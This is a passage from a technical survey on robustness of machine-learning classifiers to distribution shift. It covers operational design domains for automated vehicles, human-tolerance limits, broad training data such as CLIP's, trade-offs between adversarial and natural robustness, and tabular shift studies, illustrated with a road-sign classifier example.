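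The methods in this section cannot cover Y|X-shifts, because they all keep the original label $y$ for the altered picture. In principle, $G$ could alter the label too, but learning how would require labelled data from the foreign country.

### Generators that see only the training environments

In his later thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey extends the approach to data from several known environments. He trains MUNIT only on pictures from the training environments, so the generator learns how those environments differ with no pictures from the target environment. The datasets include satellite images and tissue slides from several hospitals. This test is more realistic than the ImageNet-C experiment because a company rarely has pictures from its next region when it trains. The next region may still differ in some new way, which is a limitation of every method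 based on past environments.

For the slides and satellite images, Robey chose the final models using a validation set from outside the training distribution. A company copying this procedure would need some labelled data from an additional environment to choose its model, even though it would not need that data to train its generator.

The thesis also contains a method for certifying networks against real-world shifts. The method encloses S-shaped functions, such as the sigmoid, between straight-line segments and refines the segments where necessary. The experiments use MNIST and CIFAR10, whose images are far smaller than those from a road camera.

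## Limits taken from the deployment and from human tolerance

Wong and Kolter set the radius of their learned set from the most unusual pair in their data, so the radius depends on which pictures happened to be taken. Safety engineers usually write down the conditions in which a system must work first instead, then collect data and run tests to match. For the sign company, the limit on snow would come from the roads its customers use, even if all its pictures were taken in July.

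### The operational design domain

For automated vehicles, this specification is the operational design domain (ODD). SAE J3016, the standard for levels of driving automation, defines the ODD as the operating conditions under which a system is specifically designed to function. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020) repeated this definition and added a list of conditions with units. ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), is its international successor. BSI, the British standards body, withdrew the 2020 list in March 2025, and its *Operational design domain* (2025) is now a guide to applying the ISO standard.

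ISO sorts the conditions into scenery (fixed things such as roads and signs), environmental conditions (weather, light and data connections) and dynamic elements (traffic and the vehicle itself). Khastgir's list gives numerical bands for many of them:

| Condition | Bands |
|---|---|
| Rain | Light below 2.5 mm/h, moderate to 7.6, heavy to 50, violent to 100, cloudburst above |
| Snowfall | Light if visibility exceeds 1 km, moderate from 0.5 to 1 km, heavy below 0.5 km |
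| Light | Day above 2,000 lux, night below 1 lux, low light in between |

The developer chooses limits on the scale that the standards supply. A trial of automated vehicles in a London park, for example, allowed rain up to 10 mm/h, wind up to 15 m/s, and light or moderate snow. ISO also lets a customer, such as a city council buying a transport service, write the specification. A general entry covers every more specific condition under it, so a developer who lists "rainfall" without a limit has included cloudbursts. Limits can depend on each other. In one of ISO's examples, a vehicle may drive at 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain.

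An ODD also determines what the vehicle should do outside the specified conditions. The vehicle compares current conditions with the specification as it drives. If it is about to leave the ODD, it should hand control to a person, switch to a reduced mode or stop safely. ISO calls for tests inside the ODD, across its boundary and outside it, including a check that the system will not start where it should not.

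This makes training easier, because the company can leave heavy snow out of its perturbation set if the classifier will not operate in it. ISO includes regions among the conditions, so the company can also exclude the country where signs have other meanings until it has labelled pictures from there.

In aviation, a 2024 concept paper from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, separates the operational domain from the ODD. The ODD describes the operating conditions of the machine-learning component and guides the management of its data, according to *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA* (2025). But *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that developers get no further guidance on how to define an ODD, and proposes a framework for doing so. *Data-centric Operational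 Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Pai and Escorihuela, 2023) had earlier suggested starting from the parameters of the data, whereas developers of road vehicles start from driving scenarios. The parameter-based version is closer to what a training procedure needs, since a perturbation set also consists of parameters and ranges.

### A specification for the road-sign classifier

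Part of the sign company's specification might read as follows:

- Region: the home country only.
- Distance: the classifier must read signs up to 50 m away.
- Light: at least 400 lux.
- Fog: an optical range of at least 200 m, or at least 400 m when the light is below 1,200 lux.
- Snow on the sign: at most 20% of its face.

The optical range is the distance over which fog weakens a beam of light to 5% of its original strength. Each metre of uniform fog removes the same fraction of the light, so the share that reaches the camera from a sign at distance $d$, with optical range $V$, is

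$$t=0.05^{\,d/V}$$

At 50 m, the fraction $t$ of the scene's light that reaches the camera through fog is 0.47 for an optical range of 200 m and 0.69 for 400 m. In a simple model of fog, the rest of the picture's brightness comes from the fog itself, which has a pixel value $A$ of about 0.8.

For the light limit, suppose the camera compensates for fading light down to 1,200 lux, and that pixel values then fall in proportion. At 400 lux they are one third of their normal value, which gives the dimming range from the first section. If $c_s(x)$ is the picture with a share $s$ of the sign's face painted white, the perturbation set is

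$$\mathcal{S}(x)=\big\{a\,[\,t\,c_s(x)+(1-t)A\,]\ :\ \tfrac13\le a\le1,\ \ 0.47\le t\le1,\ \ 0\le s\le0.2,\ \ t\ge0.69\ \text{if}\ a<1\big\}$$

The inner maximization searches over three numbers. It can run once with $a=1$ and the full range of fog, then again with dimming and the narrower range, and keep the picture with the higher loss. Black digits on a white face might differ by 0.8 in pixel value on a clear day. The lowest contrast in this set is $0.8\times0.69/3\approx0.18$. Without the rule linking fog to light, the set would also include dimming with the densest fog, and the lowest contrast would be 0.13.

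Rain is harder to include because no short formula turns a rainfall rate of 7.6 mm/h into streaks in the air and drops on a lens. The company would need a generator like those in the previous section, trained on pictures taken next to a rain gauge. The gauge readings would give the generator's settings a physical meaning, which the severity levels of ImageNet-C lack.

### Limits from human performance

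A specification can list conditions in which nobody could read the sign. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022; a different Hu from the critic of f-divergence balls) propose a limit that avoids this. If a change to a picture does not affect people's decisions, it should not affect the model's. Kang and colleagues had decided where to stop by inspecting distorted images themselves, while Hu, Salay and colleagues measured the stopping point with about 2,000 participants.

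They needed a common scale for different kinds of change. The settings of an editing program don't provide one, since brightening a dark picture makes objects easier to see and brightening a bright one makes them harder to see. They used an existing measure of image quality called visual information fidelity (VIF), which is 1 for a picture as good as the original and falls towards 0 as the picture gets worse. The visual change is

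$$\Delta_v=1-\mathrm{VIF}$$

They set $\Delta_v$ to zero if the edit improves the picture or is invisible by a second measure. To choose the edits, they compared 50 transformations with a checklist of hazards in computer vision and kept 45 that could cause a dangerous error. After removing those without a continuous range and those that duplicated a hazard, they tested eight.

Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and answered "car" or "not car". No one saw two versions of the same picture. Each transformation was tested on 1,000 pairs of original and altered ImageNet pictures, and five people judged each picture, which gave 80,000 answers. Hu, Salay and colleagues sorted the pairs by visual change, smoothed the results, and looked for the point where people did significantly worse than on the originals. They did this once for accuracy and once for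 how often people gave the same answer to both versions. They repeated the experiment for four transformations on CIFAR10, whose pictures are much smaller.

| Change | ImageNet, accuracy | ImageNet, same answer | CIFAR10, accuracy | CIFAR10, same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

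People tolerated very large changes, though they tolerated less in small pictures. The thresholds therefore apply to one task and one kind of picture, and the sign company would have to run its own experiment. The contrast row also suggests that the estimates are rough, because on ImageNet people's answers became less consistent long before their accuracy fell, while on CIFAR10 their accuracy fell first.

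Hu, Salay and colleagues then tested 13 image classifiers on changes within the human limits, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, fell only from 99.57% to 99.07% under frost, while that of a standard CIFAR10 network fell from 99.52% to 93.59% under JPEG compression. Another CIFAR10 network ranked second of seven for accuracy under JPEG compression but last for giving the same answer before and after the change, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed its inconsistency.

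The headline result is weaker evidence against the models than it sounds, because the test was stricter for models than for people. A change counted as tolerable for people until the data showed a significant drop, whereas a model failed unless the data showed, with 95% confidence, that there was no drop. With normally distributed estimates, a model whose accuracy did not change would pass only about one time in twenty. The larger gaps on CIFAR10 are evidence of a weakness, but a gap of half a point or less on ImageNet may not matter much.

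For training, the limit defines a perturbation set. If $T(x,c)$ is the picture after an edit with settings $c$, and $\tau$ is the threshold, then

$$\mathcal{S}(x)=\{\,T(x,c)\ :\ \Delta_v(x,T(x,c))\le\tau\,\}$$

Hu, Salay and colleagues suggest that training on altered pictures from this range might let models meet the requirements, but they did not test this. The threshold describes average human performance, so some pictures within it may be illegible. Random sampling would therefore again be safer than a worst-case search.

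The sign company can use human performance to correct its specification. If people start to misread signs when less than half the light gets through the fog, the company's limit of 0.47 is slightly too low. The company can raise the minimum optical range from 200 m to about 216 m, or require the classifier to read signs only up to 46 m away. The specification limits training to conditions that the classifier will meet, and the experiment is a way to check whether the labels are still correct in those conditions.

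### Nearly ten million combinations

A complete specification has far more than three parameters. Ten factors at five levels each give $5^{10}=9{,}765{,}625$ combinations, and photographing one sign in all of them, at one picture a minute, would take more than 18 years. Vehicle testing multiplies the number of cases further. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) crosses operating conditions with 21 driving behaviours to produce test scenarios. Testing each factor separately is not enough, because it would miss combined effects such as heavy rain in a strong wind, which Khastgir warns developers to consider.

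Sampling solves much of this problem. If one combination in a thousand makes the classifier fail, 3,000 random combinations have a 95% chance of including at least one failure, but the chance drops to 0.03% if only a single combination fails. The company can also choose combinations so that every pair of levels appears together at least once. There are 1,125 such pairs and each combination contains 45 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen combinations are enough. These would find a failure caused by fog and low light together, but might miss one that also requires snow on the sign.

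The number of combinations matters less for training if the transformations are differentiable, because PGD can search the parameters without listing every combination. It already does this for 150,528 pixel values, and ten parameters are far fewer. The search may still miss the worst combination, so a low loss does not prove that the classifier is safe throughout the ODD.

A list of permitted conditions also doesn't show how often they occur. ISO gives all attributes equal importance, and Hu, Salay and colleagues sampled their edit settings uniformly, though they acknowledged that heavy snow matters less for cars in the tropics. Developers can add probabilities from weather records. IEC (2024), a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, includes rainfall frequencies and regional probabilities of snowfall. But separate frequencies don't give the frequency of a combination.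 If a road has fog 5% of the time and strong wind 10% of the time, multiplying the two gives 0.5%, but the true figure may be close to zero because strong wind usually disperses fog.

### Conditions that nobody listed

ISO accepts that no practical ODD will cover everything a vehicle encounters. For instance, the sign company's specification leaves out graffiti and signs faded by the sun. It also leaves out the new camera, because an ODD describes the vehicle's surroundings. ISO covers conditions inside the vehicle only in an optional annex.

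The system can monitor conditions and stop when it leaves its operational design domain. This works well for conditions listed in the specification. For example, a light sensor can detect that the level has fallen below 400 lux, and the classifier can then hand over to the driver. But a monitor that checks only listed conditions will not react to an unlisted one, such as graffiti. The company can add graffiti to the specification after the first failures, but that will not protect the drivers involved in them.

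Even listed conditions are hard to monitor precisely. Khastgir notes that rain can vary within seconds and over tens of metres, so rain at the vehicle may be much heavier than a gauge's average reading. The system also needs time to hand over control before conditions become too bad. Both are reasons to train on a somewhat wider range than the specification permits, so that the classifier still works while the vehicle is leaving the ODD.

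### Tasks that people cannot do

Human tolerance gives no limit for tasks people cannot do. Nobody can tell from a row of the online retailer's purchase data whether the customer will buy again, so nobody can judge how far the numbers may change before the answer changes. For some tables, repeated measurements offer a partial substitute. If two tests of the same blood sample usually differ by up to 3%, a diagnosis should not depend on a difference of that size. This sets a limit for measurement error but not for changes in the patients.

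A written specification would have been more useful to the retailer. Its earlier discounts had never exceeded 20%, so it could have made that a limit of the model's ODD. "Buy one, get two free" is a discount of 67%, and a monitor would have reported the breach on the first day of the campaign. The retailer could then have stopped relying on the model's predictions, but it would still have had to wait a year for the outcomes it needed to train a new model.

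## Broad training data instead of a described set

A company that cannot list every condition could instead collect the most varied pictures it can find and train on them in the ordinary way, without describing snow, glare or graffiti. The case for doing this is that robustness to described changes rarely carries over to natural shifts, and that varied data has helped with natural shifts that nobody described.

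In 2020, Taori and colleagues provided the first large body of evidence for both claims. They tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions, which took about a billion predictions.

### Separating robustness from accuracy

A classifier may do well on winter pictures only because it is good at reading signs in general. Taori and colleagues illustrate this with two models. The first model's accuracy drops 5 points, from 80% on the standard test set to 75% on a shifted one. The second drops 14 points, from 90% to 76%, but is still slightly more accurate than the first on the shifted set.

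To separate the two effects, they took the models trained without any robustness method and fitted a curve $\beta$ that predicts shifted accuracy from standard accuracy. (The curve is a straight line once both accuracies are converted to log-odds.) The effective robustness of a model $f$ is its distance above this curve:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test set and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted one. Relative robustness compares a model $f'$ with the model $f$ it was before someone applied a robustness method:

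$$\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_2(f')-\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

Suppose ordinary models with 80% standard accuracy typically reach 68% on the shifted pictures, and those with 90% reach 80%. The first model then has an effective robustness of $75-68=+7$ points and the second has $76-80=-4$. If adversarial training turned the second model into the first, the first model's relative robustness is $75-76=-1$. It is unusually robust for its standard accuracy, but the company would have read more winter signs correctly with the second model. Taori and colleagues therefore require a useful method to improve both effective and relative robustness.

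### What the 204 models showed

The models included 78 ordinary ones, 86 that used a robustness method, and 30 trained on much more data than the standard ImageNet training set. ImageNetV2 is an attempt to reproduce ImageNet's test set. An ordinary model's accuracy on the original test set predicted its accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, and most models with a robustness method followed nearly the same trend. People do about equally well on both test sets, so wrong labels or illegible pictures do not explain why the models do worse on ImageNetV2.

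Robustness to synthetic shifts was a poor predictor of robustness on ImageNetV2. Excluding the ordinary models, the correlation between the two was 0.24 for image corruptions (about 6% of the variation) and −0.05 for norm-bounded attacks. Some single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, were better predictors than the average over all corruptions, but training on them didn't give models much effective robustness.

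Adversarial training helped with some natural shifts. One test used short stretches of video and counted a model as correct only if it classified every one of about twenty neighbouring frames correctly. Another, ImageNet-R, used paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects.

| Adversarially trained models | Natural shift | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
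| Average | Neighbouring frames, ImageNet-Vid-Robust | +6.7 points | −8.5 points |
| Average | Neighbouring frames, YTBB-Robust | +4.9 points | −0.7 points |
| One model with an added denoising step | Renditions, ImageNet-R | +22.7 points | +5.7 points |

(The relative figures for video are averages over ResNet-50 models.) The video result makes sense, because neighbouring frames differ only slightly, much like pictures inside a norm ball. But the models lost so much accuracy in gaining this consistency that ordinary models still did better on the worst frames. The ImageNet-R result is an exception, since that model gained on both measures, and nothing in the definition of a norm ball suggests that it would help with paintings.

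More training data gave the most consistent gains, though in 2020 they were small. These are the effective robustness figures on ImageNetV2:

| Model | Extra training data | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet pictures from 11,000 classes | +2.1 points |
| ResNeXt | 1 billion Instagram pictures | +1.5 points |
| EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent) | 300 million pictures held by Google | +1.1 points |
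| ResNet-101 | The same 300 million pictures | −0.2 points |

The last two rows show that a large dataset is not enough by itself. Taori and colleagues also trained models on random fractions of ImageNet, as small as 1/32, and on fewer classes. Accuracy fell with less data, but effective robustness stayed the same. On ImageNet-R, the gains from extra data were much larger, up to 29.1 points, though again not for every model.

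The study supports the first claim for norm-bounded attacks, standard augmentations and architecture changes. It provides little evidence about distributionally robust optimization, because Taori and colleagues could not find any ImageNet models trained that way.

### Augmentations that resemble the test

One explanation for the weak transfer is that a described change helps only with changes that look like it. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found a way to measure this. They represent a transformation $t$ by the average change $f(t)$ it causes in the last hidden layer of a network. The distance from an augmentation scheme to a corruption is then

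$$d=\min_{a\in A}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\big\|$$

where $A$ is a large sample of the scheme's transformations and $c$ is a random instance of the corruption. Like Wong and Kolter's test for learned sets, this measures coverage without tightness, since only the closest transformation counts.

Mintun and colleagues trained networks with all 512 combinations of nine simple edits. For 12 of 15 corruptions, a smaller distance between the edits and the corruption went with a lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6. Some of the similarities were not obvious. Overlaying shifted copies of a picture makes it look blurred, so training on such overlays protects against motion blur even without any blur in the training set.

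They then built a new test from the ten of thirty candidate corruptions that were least similar to ImageNet-C. They set the severity so that both tests would be equally hard for a network with default training. The table gives error rates.

| Training | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment (a learned mix of edits) | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% |
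| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

Patch Gaussian improved on default training by 8.8 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.1 on the new corruptions. The combination of DeepAugment (which alters a picture's representation inside a network) and AugMix kept more than half of its gain, 9.4 points out of 17.1. So training on a broad set of described changes does help somewhat with changes outside the set. Mintun and colleagues also found that the harm from adding many irrelevant edits is much smaller than the benefit from adding a few relevant ones, and that even a small share of relevant edits is enough. The sign company can therefore include many kinds of change with little harm when it trains on random samples. Irrelevant kinds do more harm in a worst-case search, as the earlier examples of loose sets showed.

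The same comparison gives some support to training on broad data. A network trained on a very large collection of weakly labelled pictures had an error of 38.1% on ImageNet-C and 39.2% on the new corruptions, lower than every method in the table. The network was also larger, so its training data may not account for all of the improvement.

All of these corruptions are synthetic. But Mintun and colleagues suggest that studies may disagree about transfer from synthetic to natural shifts because they compared different pairs of shifts, some more similar than others. Before training, the sign company could use their similarity measure to check how close its simulated snow is to a few photographs of real snow.

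### How protection against attacks can increase reliance on backgrounds

Training against a described set can also make a model worse under other shifts. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, show why with a linear model that predicts a number $y$ from features $x$ with weights $\theta$. If an attacker can change the features by at most $\epsilon$ in the norm $p$, the worst squared error is

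$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\big(y-\theta^\top(x+\delta)\big)^2=\big(|y-\theta^\top x|+\epsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2$$

where $q$ is the dual norm of $p$ (2 if $p$ is 2, and 1 if $p$ is $\infty$). The attack adds more error when the weights have a larger norm.

Suppose that in the company's summer pictures, a measurement of the sign's shape and a measurement of the foliage behind it both equal $y$ exactly. A model with weights $(1,0)$ uses only the shape, and one with weights $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ uses both. Both models predict $y$ exactly on unaltered pictures. An $\ell_2$ attack of size $\epsilon$ can shift the first model's prediction by $\epsilon$ but the second's by only $0.71\epsilon$, because the attacker has to split its budget between two features. Adversarial training therefore selects the model that relies on foliage. In a new region where the foliage is unrelated to the sign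 and both measurements have mean 0 and variance 1, the shape-only model still makes no errors, while the other has a mean squared error of 0.5.

An $\ell_\infty$ attack can change every feature by the full amount, so spreading the weights doesn't help. Adversarial training still favours foliage if it has a larger scale. If the foliage measurement equals $3y$, a weight of $\tfrac13$ on it alone is enough to predict $y$, and the attack can shift the prediction by only $\epsilon/3$.

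Moayeri and colleagues compared 20 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones. When they replaced the backgrounds of objects with backgrounds from other classes, nine of the ten networks trained against $\ell_2$ attacks lost more accuracy than ordinary networks, but only five of the ten trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks did. One adversarially trained ResNet-50 lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% after ordinary training. The adversarially trained networks also kept a smaller share of their ImageNet accuracy than ordinary networks on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions and places. On ImageNet-C, which leaves objects on their usual backgrounds, they kept about the same share as ordinary networks.

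The background tests are good evidence for the mechanism. The ObjectNet comparison is weaker evidence because ordinary models with low accuracy may also keep a smaller share of it on ObjectNet. Comparing against Taori and colleagues' curve would have controlled for that. The harm is also specific to shifts that break a link between an object and its surroundings, which fits the gains on video frames and renditions.

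### Robustness to attacks on shifted data

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, attacked shifted pictures to test whether the defences of 706 models still work in conditions such as snow. On CIFAR10, the model that did best under familiar conditions withstood the attack it was trained against on 70.8% of ordinary test pictures and 44.5% of shifted ones. It withstood unfamiliar kinds of attack on 35.8% of ordinary pictures.

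For natural shifts on CIFAR10, robustness on shifted pictures was close to 0.64 times robustness on ordinary pictures, minus 6.3 points. If that trend continued, even a model that withstood every attack on ordinary pictures would withstand only about 58% of attacks on naturally shifted ones. Li and colleagues found that extra data, augmentation and better architectures help, but they conclude that existing methods will not be enough.

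Transfer also fails from shifts to attacks. A model designed to withstand corruptions was 83.5% accurate on shifted pictures, while the best adversarially trained model in the same comparison was 79.1% accurate. The model designed for corruptions was only 1.0% accurate under attack.

### When transfer comes with a guarantee

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, asked in 2022 what would have to be true for robustness to carry over. A model trains against a threat model $S$ and then meets a larger one, $T$, that contains $S$. Let $h(x)$ be the features the model computes from a picture. Their variation over a threat model $N$ is the largest distance between the features of two permitted versions of the same picture, averaged over pictures:

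$$V(h,N)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)}\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2\Big]$$

The worst-case loss under $T$ exceeds the worst-case loss under $S$ by at most a constant times $V(h,T)$. The company does not know $T$, so it can only reduce $V(h,S)$. Reducing $V(h,S)$ helps if there is an expansion function $s$, with $s(0)=0$, such that $V(h,T)\le s(V(h,S))$ for every model the company might train.

Often no such function exists. If $S$ contains only dimming, a network could compute features that dimming does not change, so $V(h,S)=0$, and still react strongly to snow. Dai and colleagues prove that an expansion function exists for linear features and norm balls, provided the features do not respond far more strongly to some directions of change than to others. They could not prove this for neural networks. In measurements on several hundred saved networks, doubling the radius of an $\ell_\infty$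 ball multiplied the variation by at most 1.72, but adding $\ell_\infty$ changes to an $\ell_2$ ball multiplied it by up to 16.

Dai and colleagues add the variation over $S$ to the adversarial loss during training. On CIFAR10, a network trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks originally withstood every one of several attack types on 2.5% of pictures. The new method raised this to 12.6% but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 82.8% to 72.9%. Dai and colleagues admit that their bounds can be loose. For natural shifts, the more serious difficulty is that nobody can check the condition that an expansion function exists, because nobody can write down $T$.

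### What CLIP gained from its data

The gains from data looked modest in 2020, and Taori and colleagues expected progress to require new algorithms. OpenAI then trained CLIP to match 400 million pictures from the web with the text that accompanied them. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a stop sign" and choosing the best match. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while CLIP models lose about 6. CLIP models also lose much less on sketches, renditions and ObjectNet, although nobody had specified any of these shifts for their training.

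Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness. To isolate the effect of language, they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained one set of models on the pictures with this text and another on the same pictures with ordinary class labels. Both sets of models followed roughly the same line on most shifts, so the text did not add effective robustness.

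They also did the reverse, removing most of the language from a dataset of 15 million Flickr pictures on which CLIP training does produce robustness. They trained a network on the pictures alone, then trained it to classify using 1.7 million of them, each labeled with a class name that appeared in its text. The network reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP training, and had similar effective robustness. Neither changing the phrases used for classification nor CLIP's type of loss function explained the robustness gains. To rule out dataset size, Fang and colleagues relied on the earlier experiments with fractions of ImageNet. The remaining explanation was the distribution of the training pictures.

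The experiments on language are convincing. The conclusion about size is less secure, because those earlier experiments used only datasets smaller than ImageNet, and Taori and colleagues had warned that size might matter above that point. Fang and colleagues attribute the gains to diversity, but they compared a few datasets and did not measure how diverse each one was. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) reports that models that learn from pictures and text in other ways also became robust when they had enough data, which suggests that CLIP is not a special case.

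The sign company would probably not use CLIP unchanged, but would continue training it on its own summer pictures. Fang and colleagues cite earlier work in which effective robustness fell almost steadily during such training. A company that starts from a broad model should therefore measure the model's accuracy on unfamiliar pictures before and after further training, or it may lose the broad model's advantage without noticing.

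### Robustness or familiar pictures

CLIP was trained on 400 million pictures, so its training data may have included pictures like those in the tests. Two studies examined this, and their findings seem at first to disagree.

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed every training picture more similar to the test sets than ImageNet's own pictures are. Models trained on the rest lost little accuracy and still generalized far better than ImageNet models with the same standard accuracy, so near-copies of the test pictures cannot explain the gains.

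*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) trained CLIP only on natural photographs from LAION, a public collection of web pictures and their captions, after using classifiers to remove paintings, sketches and other renditions. At every dataset size, the model was clearly less accurate on renditions than a CLIP model trained on equally many unfiltered pictures. The researchers estimated that renditions make up between 8% and 14% of the 200 million pictures they started from, or roughly 16 to 28 million, which is many times the size of the ImageNet training set.

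The two results are compatible. A model needs to have seen sketches, though not necessarily of this particular dog. For the sign company, pictures of snow on cars and fences might help a model read snowy signs, but a collection with no snow probably would not. A model that seems to generalize to a new kind of shift may therefore be generalizing within a kind of picture that its training data already covered.

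Described changes are also still widely used. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) calls data augmentation a dominant approach to corruption robustness. It also reports that features that withstand corruptions are rarer in the deeper layers of a network.

### Broad data as an unstated threat model

A broad dataset protects a classifier against the conditions its pictures happen to show, so it is also a threat model, though an unstated one. If the classifier failed in fog, that would refute a claim that it withstands fog down to a stated optical range, but not a claim that it learned from 400 million pictures.

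Rare conditions also get little weight in ordinary training. Suppose one web picture in 10,000 shows a road sign, and one in 100 of those signs has snow on it. A collection of 400 million pictures then contains 400 of snowy signs. If there are 200 types of sign, that is two pictures of each type, and all 400 together get one millionth of the weight in the average loss. The model may still read snowy signs well because of what it learned from other snowy pictures, but the size of the collection is not evidence that it will.

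People can measure at least part of this coverage, as the estimate for renditions shows. The company could search a public collection such as LAION for the pictures most similar to a hundred winter photographs, or train a classifier to count the snowy pictures in it. It could not do this for CLIP's original training data, which OpenAI has kept private. The company also could not tell from a count whether the labels are right for its purpose, and even a huge collection would not solve the problem of signs whose meaning depends on the country.

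These objections are reasons to measure broad data, but they do not make described sets a better starting point. On the natural shifts in these studies, varied data usually gave larger gains than described changes. The sign company should probably start from a model trained on broad data, then use its specification to find which conditions the data missed and add pictures or simulated changes for those.

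### Adapting after deployment

Some shifts will be missing from both the data and the specification. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, discuss the same problem for attacks. They cite an earlier benchmark in which the best available defence withstood the worst of a wide range of attacks only 3.3% of the time. Since no single model seems likely to withstand every future attack, they argue that a defence should also include a quick way to update the model. They call this property adversarial resilience and define it by four conditions:

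- The error on types of attack that have appeared before stays below a limit $\delta_k$.
- When a new type appears, the error stays below a looser limit $\delta_u$.
- Within a time $\Delta t$, an updated model brings the error on the new type below $\delta_k$ as well.
- The error on unaltered inputs always stays below a limit $\delta_c$.

The definition concerns attackers, and Dai and colleagues mention changes in the data distribution only as an open problem, but the definition is easy to apply to the sign company. Suppose the company accepts an error rate of 3% in known conditions and 15% in new ones, and allows itself 14 days to adapt. If its classifiers read 100,000 signs a day and a new condition affects all of them, they could make up to $0.12\times100{,}000\times14=168{,}000$ additional errors before the update. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the vehicles do when their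 classifiers misread a sign.

Dai and colleagues list several obstacles. The defender sees the altered inputs but not their correct labels or the original versions. The defender may have only a few examples, some of which attackers may have designed to mislead it, and the model may lose its old robustness while it learns the new kind. Some of these obstacles are easier to handle with a natural shift such as snow, because there is no attacker and the company can pay people to label pictures. Forgetting remains a problem, because a model that trains on January's pictures may get worse at July's. For the online retailer, $\Delta t$ could not be shorter than the year it waits for outcomes.

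They also propose a simpler version, in which the defender eventually learns the formula behind each new attack and can apply it to the original training data. Snow has no formula, but the company could use the first winter's pictures to train a generator like those of Robey and colleagues, then apply it to its labelled summer pictures. It would then be training against a described set, though one it described only after the first failures. Until that update is ready, the drivers depend on the original model, so the company still has to decide before deployment which data and changes to train on.

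## Which shifts occur, and how large they are

The choice of training changes should depend on which shifts usually happen. In *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, a talk about robust training, Namkoong argues that researchers mostly choose uncertainty sets for mathematical convenience and leave the details to the modeller. Few check whether the sets resemble real shifts.

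The most direct evidence comes from tabular data. The August 2025 version of *On the Need of a Modeling Language for Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) covers eight datasets, 172 pairs of source and target distributions, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. It reports that Y|X-shifts were the most common, that robust methods did no better than ordinary ones, and that model type and tuning mattered more than the uncertainty set or its radius.

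### Seven shifts from the 2023 study

The 2023 version describes individual shifts. Liu and colleagues trained 22 algorithms, with 200 settings each, on census and traffic data. They measured how much accuracy the best XGBoost model (a combination of many decision trees) lost on the target, and how much of that loss came from a change in the relation between input and label. The last column shows how well a straight line predicts a model's target accuracy from its source accuracy, where 1 is a perfect fit.

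| Task | Source and target | Accuracy lost | Share due to a changed relation | Fit ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California, Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% | 0.19 |
| Residential mobility | Mississippi, Hawaii | 8.3 points | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi trips | New York, Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska, Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% | 0.38 |
| Traffic accidents | California, Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% | 0.04 |
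| Public health insurance | 2010, 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income | Mostly young, mostly older Californians | 11.2 points | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues constructed the last shift by changing the proportions of the two age groups, because they found few natural shifts that were mainly X-shifts. The fit was good only in the last two rows. So the pattern that Taori and colleagues found for images, where standard accuracy almost determines shifted accuracy, does not hold under strong Y|X-shifts, and the model that does best in California, for example, may not do best in Oregon.

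The 2023 paper also reports that, among 169 pairs with a loss of more than 8 points, Y|X-shifts accounted for over half of the loss in 87.2% of pairs and over 60% of it in 70.2%. These percentages are uncertain because the paper's introduction gives 80% instead, and neither 87.2% nor 70.2% of 169 is close enough to a whole number of pairs. They probably refer to a smaller group. All the figures support the conclusion that Y|X-shifts usually account for most of the loss, but only when the loss is large. Most of the shifts were also between places with different laws and economies, and the one natural shift over time in the table was mainly an X-shift.

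Older benchmarks contain milder shifts. Liu and colleagues compared them using relative regret:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_Q[L(\text{model trained on the source})]}{\mathbb{E}_Q[L(\text{best model for the target})]}-1$$

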